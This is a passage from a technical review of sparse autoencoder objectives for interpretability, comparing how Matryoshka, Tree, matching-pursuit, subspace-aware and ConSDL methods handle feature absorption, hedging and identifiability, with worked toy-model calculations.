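Absorption still lowers the loss for the full SAE by 0.054, but it leaves the first prefix with nothing to reconstruct the input. Switching the parent's latent back on lowers the absorbed dictionary's loss, but that loss is still higher than the true dictionary's. The new loss therefore reverses the ranking of the two dictionaries.

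Bussmann and colleagues tested the idea on a tree of planted features in 20 dimensions, in which each child could fire only with its parent. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with one latent per feature, and drew new prefix lengths for the Matryoshka SAE at every training step. In the standard SAE, a parent's latent stopped firing when a child fired. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent's latent kept firing, and each decoder direction closely matched one planted feature, apart from small components of other features. These results measure how well the SAEs recovered the planted features, but not the loss of the true dictionary.

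### The cost of short prefixes

Hedging would produce small components like those. A short prefix is a very narrow SAE, so its latents reduce their error by including some of the features the prefix lacks.

We can calculate the size of the effect for the parent and child, which fire together on 5% of inputs, while the parent fires alone on 20%. For simplicity, drop the sparsity penalty and the factor ½. Suppose the parent's latent turns towards the child by an angle θ and the child's latent turns away from the parent by the same angle, which keeps the two at right angles. The total error over both prefixes is then

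2 × 0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

The true dictionary doesn't minimize the Matryoshka loss either. The loss is lowest at an error of about 7°, where it is 0.044, compared with 0.050 for the true dictionary. A one-layer encoder can produce the codes by using the latents' own directions as weights. A 7° error would still pass even a strict matching threshold.

In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss of each prefix by a coefficient β. With β = 0 for every prefix except the full SAE, this is a standard SAE, which shows absorption. With a very large β, the short prefix is trained almost as if it were the whole SAE, so it hedges as much as a narrow SAE would. In the example above, the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 0.5β/(1 + β), so θ is 13° for a very large β, 7° for β = 1 and 3° for β = 0.25.

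But β can't be too small, or absorption pays again. At λ = 0.1, the absorbed dictionary has a lower loss than the true one once β falls below about 0.16. At λ = 0.01, this happens only below about 0.012, where the tilt from hedging is just 0.2°. A small sparsity penalty therefore makes the compromise much easier, at least between these two dictionaries. (Partial absorption might still have a lower loss than either.)

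Chanin and colleagues looked for a compromise between hedging and absorption on planted data with one parent, firing on 25% of inputs, and three children, each firing on 15% of the inputs that contained the parent. The short prefix had one latent. At β = 0.25, the SAE learned a nearly perfect representation. They explain this as a cancellation in the encoder of the parent's latent, where hedging adds a positive component of each child and absorption adds a negative one. But this does not make the true dictionary a minimum, because in the decoder a missing child and the shrinkage both turn the parent's column towards that child.

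Chanin and colleagues also trained Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefix lengths on Gemma-2-2B, using ten seeds for each setting. In the loss, the full SAE had weight 1, and each shorter prefix had a fixed fraction of the next longer one's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, did better than a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on three measures, including sparse probing. Higher fractions did better on a test of removing spurious correlations, which they could not explain. They also found that a single coefficient can't always balance hedging and absorption for every feature, and suggested learning one per latent.

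Ordering the latents assumes that general features reduce the error more than specific ones. With the firing rates above, a single latent along the child leaves less error than one along the parent if the child fires more than about 2.2 times as strongly as the parent. The first latent would then mostly represent the child, and the short prefix would no longer protect the parent.

Nor does the Matryoshka loss solve the problem of overlap, as the experiment with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions showed.

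### Penalties on similar latents

An absorbed latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its parent's latent, while the planted features are at right angles to each other. This suggests penalizing similarity between latents. Till proposed discouraging latents that represent common combinations of features by adding the absolute cosine similarity of every pair of latents to the loss.

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested two loss penalties with two groups of two features, where the true directions form a cross and the SAE learns the diagonals. Penalizing either the average similarity or the average absolute similarity did not help the SAE learn the true directions.

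The diagonals are the true cross turned by 45°, so both arrangements have four pairs of directions at right angles and two pairs pointing in opposite directions. Any penalty that depends only on those angles adds the same amount to both losses, however large its weight, so the diagonals still have the lower loss.

The absolute version also created a new way for training to get stuck. In some runs, two latents collapsed onto the same direction, at right angles to the other two. One of them would have to turn through 180° to become useful. Its absolute similarities with the other three latents add up to 1 at the start and end of that turn, but to about 2.12 at 45°. The penalty therefore keeps the latent from turning, which adds an optimization failure to the objective failure the penalty was meant to fix.

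A penalty on cosine similarity is much more promising for a nested pair at right angles. At λ = 0.1 and the firing rates used above, absorption lowers the average loss by only 0.0027. A penalty of 0.005 times the absolute cosine similarity adds 0.0035 to the absorbed dictionary's loss, so the true dictionary has the lower loss. This penalty is also strong enough to stop the true latents from drifting towards each other.

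The same penalty does harm when the planted features overlap. Suppose two features are 60° apart and each fires alone on 5% of inputs. The penalty then turns each latent at least 6° away from its feature. If each fires alone on only 1% of inputs, the penalty pushes the latents apart until they are perpendicular. A similarity penalty therefore works only if the features are nearly perpendicular, or at least common enough that the reconstruction error keeps the latents close to them.

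Later penalties are more selective. Choi and colleagues penalize similarity above a margin, and only between latents active on the same input. In a dictionary of 12,288 latents trained on an image model, this reduced the number of near-duplicates from 5,564 to 1. But the penalty can't detect full absorption, because the parent's latent and the child's latent are never active on the same input.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, penalize squared similarities among the 2k latents that respond most strongly to an input, though only k of them stay active. This larger set can include a silent parent, but the penalty, like Till's, can't distinguish the cross from the diagonals.

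### Counting bits instead of latents

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes replacing sparsity with description length, which is the number of bits needed to send an SAE's code to someone who already has the decoder, so that they can reconstruct the activations to a given accuracy. These bits must specify which latents are active and how strongly.

An L0 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for each active latent, whether the dictionary has a hundred latents or a million. A description-length penalty adds more in the larger dictionary, because it takes about 7 bits to identify one of a hundred equally common latents and about 20 bits to identify one of a million. This discourages an SAE from splitting a feature into many narrow latents unless they improve the reconstruction enough to offset the extra bits.

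When the parent and child fire at fixed strengths, so that only the pattern of firing has to be sent, minimizing description length at best produces a tie between the true dictionary and the absorbed one. Coding each latent separately takes 1.10 bits per input for the true dictionary and 1.01 for the absorbed one, which favours absorption. Sending the child's state only when the parent is active reduces the true dictionary's total to 0.99 bits, but the best joint code for the absorbed dictionary also takes 0.99, because each dictionary's pattern of firing can be worked out from the other's. Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionaries themselves wouldn't break the tie, since both have two columns.

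Ayonrinde and his co-authors tested their approach on images of handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions used latents that represented line segments rather than whole digits or tiny fragments. This result is sensible, but the images have no planted dictionary to compare it with. They also suggested that hierarchical SAEs could give shorter descriptions. Later work used hierarchical SAEs but generally still trained them to minimize reconstruction error with a limit on active latents.

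### Trees and matching pursuit

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. The SAE reassigns unused children to other parents during training. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the input without the lower ones.

Under an L1 penalty, the rule about parents would do little by itself, because a parent's latent could satisfy it with a tiny activation while the child's latent reconstructed the parent's feature as well as its own. Tree SAEs instead limit the number of active latents at each level. A parent counts toward its level's limit however weakly it fires, so absorption can't free its place for another latent. The loss on the upper levels favours strong activations in the parent, but it also favours hedging, for the same reason as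 in a Matryoshka SAE.

Cao and colleagues analyse this loss for inputs that contain a single child concept. Let p and c be the cosine similarities of the parent's and child's latents with that concept. If the latents are nearly perpendicular, the standard error is about 1 − p² − c², and the error summed over two levels is about 2 − 2p² − c². The standard error can be zero even if the parent's latent is perpendicular to the concept (p = 0 and c = 1). The two-level error is not zero in that case, but it is lowest at p = 1 and c = 0, where the parent's latent matches the child concept instead, a possibility that Cao and colleagues acknowledge. To determine whether the planted pair minimizes the loss, the analysis would also have to include inputs on which the parent fires alone.

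Cao and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2, where the true features are unknown. By their test, Tree SAEs learned more meaningful parent–child pairs than other designs, though some pairs in the trees still failed it. They also show that firing together is not enough to identify a real pair. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time expressions such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was active. The tree design rests on the assumption that each specific feature has one parent and fires only when that parent does. A weak activation can make unrelated features appear to fit this pattern.

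Matching-pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time and do not assign them parents. Cao and colleagues describe a toy experiment from the original work on these SAEs, in which features were correlated both within and between levels of a hierarchy. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the structure, while standard and Matryoshka SAEs could not fully reconstruct the data. The method relies on parent features being at right angles to their children, though features at the same level may overlap.

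Matching pursuit doesn't favour the true dictionary for a nested pair of features with fixed strengths, even when the features are orthogonal. It reconstructs either input exactly in one step with the absorbed dictionary, but needs a second step with the true dictionary when both features fire. The absorbed dictionary has lower error if only one step is allowed, and the two tie otherwise. This fits the results on GPT-2, where matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs.

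### Features with more than one dimension

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) defines a feature as a small subspace instead of a single direction. Some language models, for example, represent the months of the year in a ring, which no single direction can capture. A subspace-aware SAE therefore divides its latents into groups that each span a small subspace. It keeps the few groups that respond most strongly to an input and doesn't penalize individual latents within them. A second term in the loss, the nuclear norm, penalizes each group according to how many dimensions it transmits and how strongly.

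Dalili and Mahdavi's proposal, unlike most of the others, comes with a proof about global minima. The proof assumes that the data contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere in a subspace, and that only one group may be active. If the groups are large enough and the penalty is not too strong, every global minimum sends almost all inputs to a single group, which spans exactly the feature's subspace.

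Splitting a feature between two groups raises the loss because the second group adds a penalty for dimensions that the first already covers. For a circle of radius 1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, the lowest loss with one group is 0.19. If two groups divide the circle into quarters and each takes a pair of opposite quarters, the lowest loss is 0.33. Under the ordinary L1 loss, by contrast, Dalili and Mahdavi show that an extra direction within the subspace lowers the loss even when the SAE already has a full set of perpendicular directions. This is the earlier argument about spare latents, applied to a feature with several dimensions.

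The theorem doesn't cover the case of two features, where merging begins. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are one-dimensional features at right angles, each group has two latents, and at most one group may be active at a time. A single group that spans both features can reconstruct f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂, but if each feature has its own group, one feature is missed whenever both are present. The nuclear norm is the same in either case, so merging gives a lower loss. If two groups may be active, the two arrangements have equal loss.

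Experiments with planted subspaces show a related weakness. With the penalty, groups that matched eight-dimensional features had an effective dimension of 7.9, close to the correct value. For groups that matched one-dimensional features, the penalty reduced the effective dimension from 7.1 to only 4.2, when it should have been 1. Those groups probably still contained parts of other features. Even when a group spans the right subspace, the loss doesn't determine which directions within it are meaningful, as Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge.

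### Replacing the encoder

Choi and colleagues kept the assumption of one direction per feature but replaced the encoder. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), finds a separate code for each input by minimizing the usual L1 loss. It then keeps the active latents and recomputes their strengths without the L1 penalty, which removes shrinkage. Finally, it updates the dictionary to reduce both the remaining error and the penalty on similar latents described above.

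Tests of ConSDL covered 16 settings, with 3,072 to 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions and about 60 active per input. In some settings all features were equally common, and in others a few were far more common than the rest. ConSDL recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in every setting. With 12,288 equally common features, the latents of a TopK SAE had an average cosine similarity of only 0.18 with the planted features.

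The ConSDL result is the best evidence so far that sparse coding can recover thousands of overlapping features when they fire independently. It also supports the suspicion that the one-layer encoder causes much of the difficulty with such data, though ConSDL changes more than the encoder. In an ablation on Pythia-160M, using separate codes without recomputing the strengths left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead.

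ConSDL chooses its codes with one objective and updates its dictionary with another, so losses are hard to compare directly, but we can still check where the updates stop. If the codes identify the right features, the true dictionary reconstructs noiseless data exactly, so the reconstruction error doesn't change it. But for a nested pair with fixed strengths, the same is true of the absorbed dictionary. The L1 step selects only the merged latent when both features fire, the recomputed strength makes the reconstruction exact, and the similarity penalty is zero because the two latents are never active together. ConSDL therefore stops the true dictionary from moving towards absorption, but it doesn't move an absorbed dictionary back towards the true one. The experiments don't test this case, because their planted features were never nested.

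### When every run agrees

ConSDL is also meant to make different seeds produce the same dictionary, which is the main aim of *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They describe this as a prerequisite for finding the true features, since two different dictionaries can't both be the true one.

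To achieve it, they allowed negative activations, added their similarity penalty and used an encoder that refines its code over five steps. They tested these changes on 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions. With random, independent directions, the average similarity between the dictionaries of two runs rose from 0.61 for a TopK SAE to 0.999 with all three changes. Most of the gain came from allowing negative activations, which raised the similarity to 0.94. The planted strengths were negative half the time, which put the ordinary TopK SAE at a disadvantage.

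These scores compare runs with each other, not with the planted features. The runs here probably did find the planted features, because their reconstruction error was almost zero and, by the uniqueness theorems, only the true dictionary should reach zero error on such data. But this evidence comes from the low error and the known sparsity, and the agreement between runs adds little to it.

When features are nested, agreement between training runs can be misleading. In the two-feature example, every SAE trained perfectly with an L1 penalty would learn the same incorrect dictionary, the absorbed one.

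The same problem arises in Nelson and colleagues' own theorem, which guarantees that SAEs with low error agree if their latents don't overlap too much and fire in varied enough combinations. One condition is that, for every latent, there are two inputs that share that latent and no other. The planted dictionary fails this condition if a child is nested, because any two inputs that contain the child also share its parent. The absorbed dictionary can meet it, because the parent's latent is silent on those inputs. The guarantee may therefore apply to the absorbed dictionary and not to the true one.

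On activations from Pythia-160M, the three changes together reduced the error but also slightly reduced the similarity between runs, from 0.81 for the TopK SAE to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimization is now the main obstacle. However, the same pattern would appear if several different dictionaries had almost the same error. The true features of Pythia-160M are unknown, so their loss cannot be compared with that of the learned dictionaries.
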